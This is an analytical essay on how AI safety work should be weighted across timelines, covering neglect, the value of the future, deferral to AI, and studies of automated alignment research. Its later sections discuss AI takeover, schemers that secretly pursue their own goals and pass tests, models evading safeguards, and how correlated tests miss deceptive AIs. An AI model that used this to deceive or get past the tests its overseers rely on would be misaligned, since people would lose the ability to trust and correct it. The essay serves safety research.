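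People can expect AI to come early without preparing for it, however. One reader of Ord's essay agreed that timelines should be broad but disputed that the field was preparing well for short ones. He said that many people were researching problems other than alignment on the assumption that there would be decades to use the results, and that he had seen almost no reports on how to solve those problems if AI came soon. A field can have many people testing language models and hardly anyone studying what a government should do in the first month. For a particular project, the quantity to estimate is how much work of that kind people will have done by 2030, which a survey of beliefs doesn't measure.

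### Choosing dates to plan for

Someone planning a career can't do much with a ratio between two windows. In *Timelines to what?*, on the blog Multiplier, the writer tlevin suggests starting from when people will make the most important decisions about AI, some of which may come well before or after any particular milestone. He takes his figures from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, and then multiplies each period by how much difference he thinks one person's work could make in it:

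| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Product | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The products add up to 103.3, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The share for the years before 2029 nearly triples, and the share for the period after 2036 goes from the largest to the smallest.

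The multipliers rest on weak evidence. They come from median answers to an internal survey that CG, presumably the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, ran in 2024. The survey question was slightly different, and tlevin says he repurposed the answers crudely and that the numbers may be totally wrong. With multipliers of 2 and 1/2 instead of 3 and 1/3, the share before 2029 would be 32 per cent, and with 5 and 1/5 it would be 59 per cent.

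Still, a multiplier of 3 is roughly consistent with the totals above. Between 2028 and 2033, total work grows by a factor of 1.6 if the field stays at its present size and by about 3 if it keeps growing at 25 per cent a year. If the relevance advantage is 1.5, work on AI in 2028 would be between 2.4 and 4.6 times as valuable as work on AI in 2033, leaving likelihood aside.

The example tlevin works through is a two-year master's degree, from 2027 to the end of 2028, that would make someone 40 per cent more effective until 2036. Without the degree, the student works through periods with 15, 25 and 20 per cent of the important decisions, for a score of 60. With it, she misses the first period and scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, so the degree narrowly wins. Once the years before 2029 count three times, the scores are 90 and 63, and it loses badly. In fact it loses with any multiplier above 1.2 for those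 years, and the figure for the years after 2036 makes no difference, because the degree has stopped helping by then. She can therefore be very unsure about the 3 and still be fairly sure about the degree. (The 40 per cent is also invented. At 100 per cent the two options would tie.)

Like the first model's ratio of 3.3, the 44 per cent is a guide to allocating the next unit of work, not the field's whole budget. According to tlevin, the field's present allocation may already be close to the adjusted shares.

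Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, prefers to pick a point on the forecast. He thinks the reasons for favouring shorter timelines are slightly stronger than those against, and concludes that people should "perhaps" focus on the 30th percentile, the date by which they think there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will have arrived. This is easy to apply, but the resulting dates differ as much as the forecasts do. The 30th percentile is late 2029 in the October 2025 figures from Metaculus and around 2044 in the panel's.

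Two of Delaney's reasons both start from short timelines being more dangerous, but they support opposite conclusions. If the overall risk is low, most of the catastrophes that could happen are on short timelines, which favours working on those. If the risk is very high, most of the worlds that can still be saved are on long timelines. On a logistic curve, the usual S-shaped model of success, the value of a little extra work is proportional to the chance of success times the chance of failure. Suppose AI has a 30 per cent chance of coming early. If the risk of catastrophe is 25 per cent on early timelines and 5 per cent on late ones, the same work does 1.7 times as much expected good when aimed at the early case. If the risks are 95 and 60 per cent, it does nearly 12 times as much when aimed at the late one. Neither calculation includes neglect, which would strengthen the argument for working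 on the early case in both.

Another of Delaney's reasons to focus on short timelines is that people can switch to longer ones if AI is slow to arrive, but may not have time to switch the other way. On the other side, junior people will have more influence in ten years, some agreements need many steps in sequence, and the American government may become more receptive. He expects people to specialise even when they agree about when AI will arrive, with staff at AI companies focusing on the next few years and high-school students looking much further ahead. Some of his other reasons concern how good the future would be if things went well, which is also a theme of the Forethought note from January 2026.

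### Ord's broad timelines and the reply to them

Ord argues that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates rather than pick one, because well-informed people have disagreed about AI timelines for years and many of them give wide ranges themselves. His own 80 per cent range runs from three years to a hundred. He warns officials in particular against using the uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever date suits them or to wait until the experts agree, which may not happen until the AI they are forecasting arrives.

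One of Ord's examples is whether to write another book. A book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving before then, so he reckons the book keeps 80 per cent of its value. That calculation gives every timeline the same leverage. If work on AI within five years is worth three times as much as work on later AI, the early scenarios carry 43 per cent of the weight, and a book that misses them keeps only 57 per cent of its value. Ord acknowledges that neglect adds a multiplier of this kind, which in some cases is larger than the chance of being too late. The book could still be his best option if his second best is only half as good.

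A long reply to the essay, almost certainly by Greenblatt, argues that most people should still focus on short timelines. It gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five. Counting from March 2026, that means September 2028 and March 2031, the same dates tlevin attributes to him. Besides citing neglect and foresight, he argues that short timelines are riskier and that people think better about things that are close. More importantly for planning, he claims that work aimed at short timelines transfers pretty well to longer ones, while long-timeline work transfers less well to short ones.

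tlevin's adjusted shares, with 44 per cent of the weight before 2029 and 56 per cent after, show how much depends on this. A project for the early years that keeps half its value later scores 0.44 + 0.5 × 0.56 = 0.72. A project for the later years scores 0.65 if it keeps a fifth of its value in the early case, but 0.78 if it keeps half. So even with those multipliers, the later project scores higher if the two transfer equally well. Greenblatt offers the asymmetry as his impression of how things go in practice and gives no examples.

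It seems right for a lot of technical work. A method for catching a deceptive model in 2027 may well lead to a better one in 2035, and the people who developed it will still be around. Policy is less clear. Ord thinks American export controls on advanced chips may have backfired by 2035, because China will have had thirteen years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. Another reader thought that AI companies had used the possibility of early AI to justify advancing the technology, supposedly so that they could lead the field and make it safe. The answer was that those companies would have pushed ahead whatever justification they had. If the reader was right, though, some work done because AI might arrive early has made it arrive sooner.

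### When the early date passes

Cotton-Barratt worried that work focused on early AI might look wasted and discredit the field, but he was imagining a one in a hundred chance that AI would come early. On the Metaculus forecast, the chance of AI by 2035 is now better than even. AI is still likely to arrive later than 2028 for people who plan around that year, since Greenblatt estimates a three in four chance that AI research won't be fully automated by that September.

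*AI 2027* will be an early test. Its writers meant it to illustrate how things might go, but many newspapers reported it as a prediction, and Ord expects people to hold the date against them. One of the writers has explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when they started, and that by the time he moved it to 2028, the draft was nearly finished and changing the year throughout would have taken a lot of work. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed, and that at 75 per cent the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. If that's right, the scenario will be off by only months, but readers who remember only the title may still consider it a false alarm.

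The first model can be used to weigh the harm of a false alarm, since with logarithmic returns a 1 per cent change has the same value whatever the total. Suppose that AI is equally likely to come early or late, and that a campaign about early AI raises the early total by 1 per cent. The campaign does more harm than good if, when AI doesn't come early, the field loses more than 1 per cent of its later work as a result. If the totals are 17,000 and 117,000 researcher-years, a gain of 170 in the early total is worth as much as a loss of 1,170 in the later one. With the odds of 2015, a loss of only about a fifth of 1 per cent would have cancelled the gain.

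Research papers rarely do this kind of damage, because hardly anyone outside the field knows what date the researchers had in mind. Public statements can, and Ord suggests giving a range in those. One could say, for example, that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. The reader who had asked Ord for advice thought this might work on policymakers, but less well on his own friends.

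## Weighing what success would be worth on each timeline

Cotton-Barratt's formula assigns the same value to preventing a catastrophe in 2027 as to preventing one in 2045. But preventing a catastrophe saves the future that follows, and that future may be better on some timelines than on others.

In a January 2026 Forethought note on short timelines, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor respond to people who say that very early AI offers the most leverage because few people are preparing for it and because an AI takeover is more likely if AI comes early. MacAskill and Taylor think both points are important, but they object that people who argue this way usually count how much risk they can remove and forget to ask how good the future would then be.

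### Two ways to improve the future

MacAskill and Taylor put futures on a scale from 0, a future in which AI has taken over, to 1, the best future anyone could achieve. Let P be the chance of avoiding a takeover, and K the average value of the future if people do avoid one. The expected value of the future is P × K, and people can raise it in two ways:

takeover impact = (increase in P) × K

trajectory impact = P × (increase in K)

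Research on stopping AI systems from deceiving their developers mostly raises P, while work on preventing a general or chief executive from using AI to stage a coup mostly raises K.

Suppose P is 80 per cent and K is 0.2, so the expected value is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Raising P by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, and raising K by 0.01 adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. A project that did both would bring the expected value to 0.81 × 0.21 = 0.1701. That gain of 0.0101 is slightly more than the 0.01 from adding the two separate gains, because the better future is also more likely to happen.

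Preventing a takeover is therefore worth less when the future it protects is likely to fall short of what it could be. If K differs between an early and a late date, equally effective work on preventing takeover has a different value on each timeline. This alone is not a reason to stop that work, because a gain of 0.01 in K may be far harder to achieve than a percentage point of safety.

### Why the date might matter

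MacAskill and Taylor consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In 2027, one of today's leading American companies would very probably do it first, in a world with no binding international agreements on advanced AI. By 2035, China has a substantial chance of being ahead, and governments will have had a decade to get used to AI at least as good as today's. MacAskill and Taylor think China and the United States are about equally likely to lead by 2045.

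Later automation has several advantages. MacAskill and Taylor expect AI to improve more slowly after automation if it comes late, partly because the obstacles that slowed progress beforehand will probably remain. Slower improvement would give governments more warning of trouble, and perhaps the help of AI systems that people can still control. Researchers would also have eight to eighteen more years to work on relevant questions in science, philosophy and institutional design. Wider use of AI could help officials make better decisions, but it could also help someone build a biological weapon. MacAskill and Taylor only weakly expect the benefits to outweigh the risks.

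The delay also has disadvantages. There are more years in which great powers could go to war or terrorists could release an engineered virus before anybody has the technology to prevent it. China is also more likely to lead, and MacAskill and Taylor think that a world dominated by China would be more likely to end up under the control of a handful of people.

### The calculation

To estimate K, MacAskill and Taylor assume that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from the chance that it is close to the best possible. For the future to be that good, four things have to go right. No group of fewer than 20 people can gain control of almost all the world's resources. No war, pandemic or similar catastrophe can ruin civilisation. Enough of the people with power must have values that would lead somewhere very good after careful reflection. And society must avoid spoiling that process,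 for instance by fixing its values too soon or failing to strike bargains between groups that want different things.

Each author gave a probability for each of these, assuming that the ones above it had gone well:

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
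| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values among those with power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **K, as published** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not the published 0.14, so either the result or one of the figures is wrong. If the figures are right, her 2035 future is about 75 per cent more valuable than her 2045 future, rather than the 93 per cent given in the note. MacAskill's figures for 2045 give 0.042 rather than 0.043, which makes no practical difference. Neither correction changes which date ranks first.

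Taylor and MacAskill both give the highest value to 2035. By Taylor's figures, preventing a takeover then is worth 0.27/0.21 = 1.29 times as much as preventing one in 2027, and by MacAskill's, 1.54 times as much. Lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case is therefore worth as much as lowering it by about 1.3 or 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

This leaves out how likely each date is. Someone who thinks 2035 is twice as likely as 2027 has to double both figures, to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

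MacAskill's figures for K are only about a fifth to a third of Taylor's, mainly because he is much more pessimistic about values. He gives some weight to the view that only people who start out broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would qualify. This gap has little effect on the choice of date, since a factor that lowers K equally on every date cancels out, but it has a large effect on the choice between the two kinds of work. If P is 80 per cent, a gain of 0.01 in K is worth about four times as much as cutting takeover risk by one percentage point on Taylor's 2027 figure, and about 18 times as much on MacAskill's.

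### Advice for researchers, funders and others

Forethought recommends that people trying to prevent a takeover concentrate on AI that arrives two to ten years from now. Within that range, it recommends that researchers and policymakers who can start immediately focus on the earlier dates, where they can plausibly achieve the extra 30 to 50 per cent, and that funders focus on dates closer to 2035. It suggests that people who want to improve the future in other ways tentatively plan for dates more than ten years away, such as 2045.

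This last piece of advice applies because P is probably higher on late dates. More people will have worked on preventing a takeover by then, they will know more, and a slower change would give them longer to respond. But today's AI systems learn from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to give them human values, and a later kind of AI might lack that advantage. MacAskill and Taylor still think a later arrival is safer overall. They are unsure whether people could raise K by more in 2045 than in 2027. People would understand the problems better in 2045, but the AI safety community would probably have less influence over the leading projects, especially if governments ran them or they were in China.

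A higher P raises the value of this work only modestly. Say the risk of takeover is 30 per cent in 2027 and 15 per cent in 2045. The same improvement in K is then worth 0.85/0.70 = 1.21 times as much in 2045, and even if the risk fell to zero it would be worth only 1.43 times as much. Few people work on these questions today. If their total work doubled by 2045 and returns were logarithmic, an extra hour would achieve half as much, which would more than cancel the advantage. So the case for planning for 2045 depends mostly on whether there will be better opportunities by then, which MacAskill and Taylor are unsure about.

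They also say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could have put 2027 first. They initially thought that long timelines would probably lead to the best futures, because short ones seemed so chaotic. They became much less sure as they made the estimates, in particular because they hadn't fully appreciated how much more likely China was to lead at a later date. They think the idea of including K matters more than the numbers.

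### How much depends on China and concentrated power

Taylor explains her figures for concentrated power in enough detail that readers can change them. She estimates how likely each country is to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world. For China she gives 10, 30 and 50 per cent on the three dates, and for the United States 85, 55 and 35 per cent. If China dominates, she gives a 50 per cent chance that a tiny group ends up in control. If the United States does, she gives 22, 10 and 7 per cent. For 2035, the total risk is 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.55 × 0.10 = 20.5 per cent, which after rounding matches the 80 per cent chance of avoiding it in the table.

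Suppose a reader thinks Chinese dominance would be no more dangerous in this respect than American dominance. With Taylor's other figures unchanged, K becomes about 0.22 for 2027, 0.31 for 2035 and 0.20 for 2045. Work towards 2027 must then cut the risk by 44 per cent more than work towards 2035, up from 29 per cent. So a reader who thinks Taylor overstates the danger of Chinese dominance should find the argument against concentrating on 2027 stronger, because China is more likely to dominate in 2035 than in 2027.

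The guesses about China help explain why 2045 comes last. They also affect the rows for values and reflection, though the note doesn't show by how much. If Taylor also gave 2045 the same chances as 2035 in those two rows, the two dates would come out almost equal.

The risk of a coup in the United States, by contrast, lowers the value of success in 2027 relative to 2035. Taylor thinks a coup is more than twice as likely in 2027 as in 2035, given American dominance, because a fast change would leave people less prepared. If the coup risk were 10 per cent on both dates, the extra risk reduction required for 2027 would fall from 29 to 14 per cent.

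MacAskill and Taylor say concentrated power is the main thing that lowers the value of the future on short timelines. But in the table, the row for extreme concentration accounts for only a small part of the gap between 2027 and 2035, and the bottom two rows account for most of it. If each had given 2027 the same chances as 2035 in those two rows, the extra risk reduction required would be 4 per cent for Taylor and 6 per cent for MacAskill. Concentrated power does affect these rows indirectly, since a hundred people could rule the world without meeting the definition of extreme concentration. But Taylor calls her numbers here "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection.

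### Whether only the best futures count

The result is even more sensitive to the assumption that a future counts for almost nothing unless it is close to the best possible. Suppose that a future without a takeover is worth half as much as a near-best one if it fails any of the four tests. Taylor's K is then about 0.61 for 2027 and 0.64 for 2035, and MacAskill's is 0.52 and 0.53:

| Value of a future that falls short of near-best | Extra risk reduction required for 2027: Taylor | MacAskill |
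|---|---|---|
| 0 (their assumption) | 29% | 54% |
| A tenth of a near-best future | 20% | 16% |
| Half of a near-best future | 5% | 2% |

The last row is too generous, because one way to fail is human extinction, which would leave very little of value. But many of the failures in the table are much less bad. For example, a peaceful, prosperous world might lock in its values a century too early, and people disagree about how much it would lose.

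People who think the best use of the far future's resources would be thousands of times better than an ordinary good use should accept something like the first row. The date should matter much less to those who think a free and comfortable world would already achieve most of the possible value. MacAskill and Taylor think their own simplifying assumptions are too strong, so they may not fully accept the first row.

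### Comparing the future's value with neglect

The AI safety headcounts used earlier imply that people will have done between 7,700 and 8,600 researcher-years of work by the end of 2027, and between 16,500 and 51,000 by the end of 2035, which is about two to six times as much. If returns are logarithmic, an extra hour cuts the risk two to six times as much in the 2027 case, before counting any advantage for foresight, and even the low end of that range is above 1.54.

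So for someone deciding how to spend an hour today, accounting for the value of the future reduces the advantage of early work but doesn't reverse it. This assumes the logarithm is still a reasonable guide with so little time left. In October 2026, the end of 2027 is less than fifteen months away, and an extra hour may do almost nothing if the problem needs some minimum amount of work that nobody can finish by then.

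The comparison is closer for funders. If a donor's investments triple by 2035, she can buy about three times as much work for the later date. Multiplying that by 1.29 or 1.54 makes waiting 3.9 or 4.6 times as good as it would otherwise be, which is within the range of two to six. So MacAskill and Taylor's different advice for researchers and funders also makes sense in Cotton-Barratt's model.

The objection may even favour early work in Cotton-Barratt's comparison between AI that arrives by 2035 and AI that arrives in the five decades after that. Preventing a takeover in 2027 is worth 1.34 times as much as preventing one in 2045 on Taylor's corrected figures, and 1.04 times as much on MacAskill's. For a takeover in 2035, the ratios are 1.75 and 1.62. If 2045 is typical of the later window, including K raises the value of early work relative to late work. The MacAskill and Taylor note mainly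 criticises concentrating on the next year or two, and citing it against all early scenarios is a misuse of it.

### What other writers made of it

A week before the note came out, Toby Ord suggested in *Propose a debate topic*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the movement debate whether it gives too little weight to longer AI timelines. A reader of the note on the same forum agreed that it does and suspected social biases, but didn't discuss the estimates.

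Delaney includes the objection in his list of reasons for and against focusing on short timelines. He accepts that the best futures may be easier to reach if people have longer to prepare, and adds that autocracies may be more likely to lead if AI comes late. He still slightly favors focusing on short timelines, but doesn't say how much weight he gives each point. One reader suggested a table scoring particular projects high, medium or low on each timeline. That would suit this objection well, because a late date can be good for one project and bad for another. Someone very unsure about dates could pick a project that scores well on every timeline.

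Ryan Greenblatt takes up the objection in his reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines. He has most sympathy for the counterargument that a large share of work should go to making the future better rather than to preventing a takeover, and that such work has more leverage on longer timelines. He doesn't currently accept either claim, though he says he is very uncertain. Someone who accepts the second claim could still focus on short timelines if her skills are suited to preventing a takeover.

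K can also enter a calculation without anyone naming it. *Timelines to what* puts 44 per cent of the weight before 2029, and its shares start from how important the decisions in each period are. If we multiply those shares by Taylor's values for K, using her 2035 figure for both periods from 2029 to 2036, the share before 2029 falls to about 40 per cent. With MacAskill's values, it falls to about 35 per cent. The two-year master's degree still loses in both cases. But a decision is important partly because of how good or bad it could make the future, so the original shares may already include part of K, and multiplying by K would count that part twice.

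### An earlier answer from 2023

In 2023, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum compared short and long AI timelines and found the case for prioritizing short ones moderately stronger, mainly because they are more neglected. Some draft readers disagreed. The writer made a partial exception for very young people, who may have much more influence if AI comes late.

The 2023 post seems at first to contradict MacAskill and Taylor on the value of the future. It says that how good we expect the future to be on a given timeline should affect our decisions only through how much we can change it. If AI arrives next year and nobody can do anything about it, our plans shouldn't depend on whether the result will be wonderful or terrible.

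The two positions are compatible, because the 2023 writer is talking about the overall expected value, P × K, while MacAskill and Taylor are talking about K alone. Suppose P is 50 per cent and K is 0.2 on one timeline, and P is 20 per cent and K is 0.5 on another. The expected value is 0.1 on both. But lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point adds 0.002 on the first timeline and 0.005 on the second, because K determines how much difference success would make.

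The 2023 writer also came close to drawing the distinction between takeover and trajectory impact. If AI comes late, people are more likely to have made it do what its developers intend, so there is more to gain from steering it towards values that give everyone's interests equal weight. If AI comes early, most of the opportunity may be in preventing a catastrophe, which many people want to prevent for their own sakes.

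An example in the same post shows how a late date can deserve equal attention in total and still get none for years. In it, 500 people work on AI safety, and AI is equally likely to arrive in 2033 or 2043. If it hasn't arrived by 2033, all 500 will spend the following decade on the 2043 case. So to give the two cases the same number of hours, they must all spend the first decade on the 2033 case.

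We can add MacAskill and Taylor's objection to this example. If returns are logarithmic and work on one case doesn't help in the other, it is best to divide hours in proportion to each case's probability multiplied by the value of success in it. If success is worth the same on both dates, everyone should work on 2033 for the first ten years, as the writer says. If success is worth 29 per cent more in 2043, 87 per cent of the first decade's work should go to 2033, and if it is worth 54 per cent more, 79 per cent should. These large differences in value move only 13 or 21 per cent of that work, because people who turn to the later case in 2033 still have ten years to work on it.

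### Does the general version need this term?

The general argument also needs a term for the value of success, and one reason has nothing to do with AI. Suppose that an engineered pandemic could end civilisation in 2030 or in 2070, and that other dangers have a 0.5 per cent chance of ending it in each year between. Civilisation then has an 82 per cent chance of surviving those other dangers until 2070.

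Cotton-Barratt's p includes the chance that civilisation ends before a late risk arrives, so the formula already gives the 2070 case 18 per cent less weight. It makes no matching reduction for the 2030 case, even though success then would be followed by the same forty years of danger, as would an early cut in the risk of nuclear war. For someone who cares only about what happens after 2070, the formula therefore overstates the value of early work relative to late work by a factor of 1.22. Adding a term for the value of success corrects this. Someone who also cares about the years in between should restore part of early work's advantage.

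Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, addresses a related problem for existential risk in general. He argues that believing risks to be very high tends to weaken the case for reducing them, across a range of assumptions. A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose every century has a one in six chance of being the last. A world that survives this century can then expect six centuries in all, counting this one, so removing this century's risk is worth one sixth of six centuries, or one century. If the risk is instead one in a hundred, the world can expect a hundred centuries, and removing this century's risk is worth one hundredth of those, which is also one century. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it shortens the expected future by the same proportion.

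The result is different if the danger is temporary, since surviving the next few decades could then secure a very long future. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the same family of models to more realistic patterns of risk, protections that last for different lengths of time, and futures that grow more valuable in different ways. These assumptions affect the value of preventing any catastrophe, but they don't affect a choice between two risks due in the same year unless surviving one would leave the world in a better state than surviving the other.

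MacAskill and Taylor's numbers don't apply directly to other risks. Their values for K depend on who is likely to lead in AI on each date and how quickly the technology will then improve. Neither factor is a reason to think that surviving a supervolcano eruption in 2035 would be worth 1.29 or 1.54 times as much as surviving one in 2027. Someone defending the general argument would have to estimate the value of success separately for each risk, or keep Cotton-Barratt's condition that all else is equal.

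## Checking the reasons that hold only for AI

The argument from deferral, unlike the argument from neglect, depends on what AI can do. If capable AI that does what people intend will help them with later problems, people should focus their own effort on problems that will arrive or must be settled before that help is available.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) discuss when this reasoning works, and they accept it for drug discovery, for example. If AI will soon make the search for new drugs much faster, searching by hand today mainly helps the patients who need those drugs before then.

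Their estimates of how fast research by AI could grow show why. They expect that if current trends continue until AI systems do as much research as all human researchers combined, AI's research effort will then grow at least 25-fold a year. At a steady 25-fold a year, AI would do about 7.5 years' worth of the world's human research in the first year and about 186 years' worth in the second.

In Cotton-Barratt's formula, this labour would add up to a huge total for any problem that can wait, so lowering the problem's priority again for deferral would count the labour twice. But the two arguments can fail separately. If AI turned out to be useless at research, the argument from deferral would fail, but the argument from neglect would still hold because people would keep joining the field for decades.

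### Problems that can't wait for AI

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer a sceptic who thinks we need to prepare only for alignment, which means getting AI to do what the people responsible for it intend. The sceptic argues that if superintelligence (AI far smarter than any human) is catastrophically misaligned, it will take over and our other preparations won't matter, and that if it is aligned, it can solve the other problems for us.

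But some problems arrive before the AI that could handle them. A political leader or the head of an AI company might use moderately capable AI to take complete control of a country. More capable AI would then come too late to undo this, because the people who had seized power would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of an AI takeover, because it is easier for AI to help people who already have power than to seize power alone. People may be able to delay other problems. For instance, an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System would leave time to ask superintelligent AI how to govern space.

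Other problems arrive late, but the chance to influence them comes early, partly because precedents last. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027, and the previous significant one had lasted nearly 60 years. Rules that diplomats write before anyone can mine asteroids could still apply when companies start mining them.

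Some preparations also take years, no matter how clever the adviser is. People who want a more responsible leader in charge of a government or an AI company when superintelligence arrives may have to act well beforehand, because leaders usually serve for several years and finding a replacement can take months or longer.

A third kind of opportunity exists only while nobody knows who will end up with power, a condition MacAskill and Moorhouse call a veil of ignorance. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. If so, they could agree in advance that the winner of the race to superintelligence will share. Once one of them has won, it has no reason to agree to share, because it could keep everything.

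This bargain works only if each extra share of power is worth less to a country than the one before. If a country valued power by its square root, the guarantee would be worth 0.45 and the gamble 0.20. A country that valued every share equally would be indifferent between them. The loser also needs some way to hold the winner to the deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest elsewhere in the paper that advanced AI could enforce treaties. But that technology might not exist until the chance to make this deal has passed.

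People can also work now to get help from AI sooner, for example by collecting the data that an AI system would need to become good at a particular task. If the amount of AI research grows 25-fold a year, moving that growth forward by three months would give people 2.2 times as much AI research on any later date. Governments can help by changing procurement rules that would keep officials from using the best systems.

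People can also influence what kind of help AI gives. A politician might ask an AI adviser how to advance his own interests, and the adviser could either oblige or offer only advice that serves the public. Companies are already writing the specifications that will influence how advisers respond. It also matters who gets the help. If only a few company leaders have superintelligent advisers, others may struggle to hold those leaders to account. Wider access would reduce that danger, as long as it excluded knowledge such as how to design biological weapons.

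MacAskill and Moorhouse expect nanotechnology and technology for reshaping human preferences to come late, so they conclude that preparing for them can mostly wait. They would still like a few people to develop expertise in them.

This reason for early priority applies only to AI, and MacAskill and Moorhouse don't use it to defend the general version. Strictly speaking, they don't defend the AI-timing version either. They care whether a problem comes before or after superintelligence, and that order could be the same even if superintelligence arrived in 2080. Their argument would support the AI-timing version only with the added claim that people will have had less help from weaker AI systems if superintelligence comes soon. That seems likely, but it is a claim about total work, which the formula already covers.

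### Three ways the help could fail

Deferral works only if the later help is aligned, arrives in time and is used. Doubts about alignment affect the decision differently from doubts about the other two conditions.

Suppose that a problem will arise some years after advanced AI, that the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being aligned, and that misaligned AI always takes over. Suppose also that aligned AI has a 70 per cent chance of being able to help in time, and that if it can, there is a 60 per cent chance that people use it and it solves the problem. AI then solves the problem in 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 34 per cent of cases, and a takeover makes the problem irrelevant in another 20 per cent. Work done today could still matter in the remaining 46 per cent.

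If we halve the chance that help comes in time, this figure rises to 63 per cent. If we instead halve the chance that AI is aligned, it falls to 23 per cent. So doubts about whether AI will help in time are a reason to start on later problems ourselves, but doubts about whether it will be aligned are mainly a reason to work on alignment. (A misaligned AI that gives subtly bad advice without taking over is a different case, because early human work might help people to notice.)

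### Can AI do alignment research?

AI might help with alignment too, and researchers have begun to test this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from the AI company Anthropic and UC Berkeley, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults in small language models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards.

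For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing how well it worked. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the result.

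Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect one. They then took the geometric mean of its scores on three to five standard tests, so a method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero overall, although its ordinary average would have been a third. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

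The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each fault, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced bad behaviour in longer simulated conversations.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for the same benchmarks. The researchers produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers earned $150 an hour.

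This comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which may have scored well by luck. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Still, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

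The agents also relied on people in other ways. People had written the benchmarks, and agents that trained against only one benchmark didn't find methods that worked more generally. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods built on one published approach. Removing the literature review lowered the score on sycophancy from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, though each condition had only one run. This reliance on people supports MacAskill and Moorhouse's point that people can make later help from AI more useful by preparing data and well-defined questions now.

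In a more ambitious test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. This is closer to what deferral requires, where each generation of AI helps to align a stronger one. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 brought the early version to an alignment score of 65 per cent, using around 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 scored 72 per cent after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some of that training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score.

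The results are weaker evidence about whether help will arrive in time. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI system has worked for days. If a trial took two days instead of half an hour, five agents could finish only five trials in 48 hours. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than AI's other abilities, which are easier to measure.

### Research that nobody can score

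In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute focus on questions that have no benchmark. They argue that automated alignment research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to sabotage it.

People can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to do catastrophic harm and see what it does. They have to test something else, such as its honesty in an experiment, and judge how much the result tells them. If they train AIs to produce research that human reviewers approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Human scientists make mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an ether that carried light waves, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon it. But an experiment that reveals a mistake about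 alignment could itself cause a catastrophe.

Even correct results can mislead when people combine them. Suppose we think an AI has a 20 per cent chance of being a schemer, meaning that it secretly pursues a goal of its own. We give it three tests, each of which misses one schemer in ten and passes every honest AI. If the tests fail independently, an AI that passes all three has about a one in 4,000 chance of being a schemer. If all three miss the same schemers, the chance is about one in 41. AI systems that share training data and methods may be especially likely to design tests that miss the same schemers.

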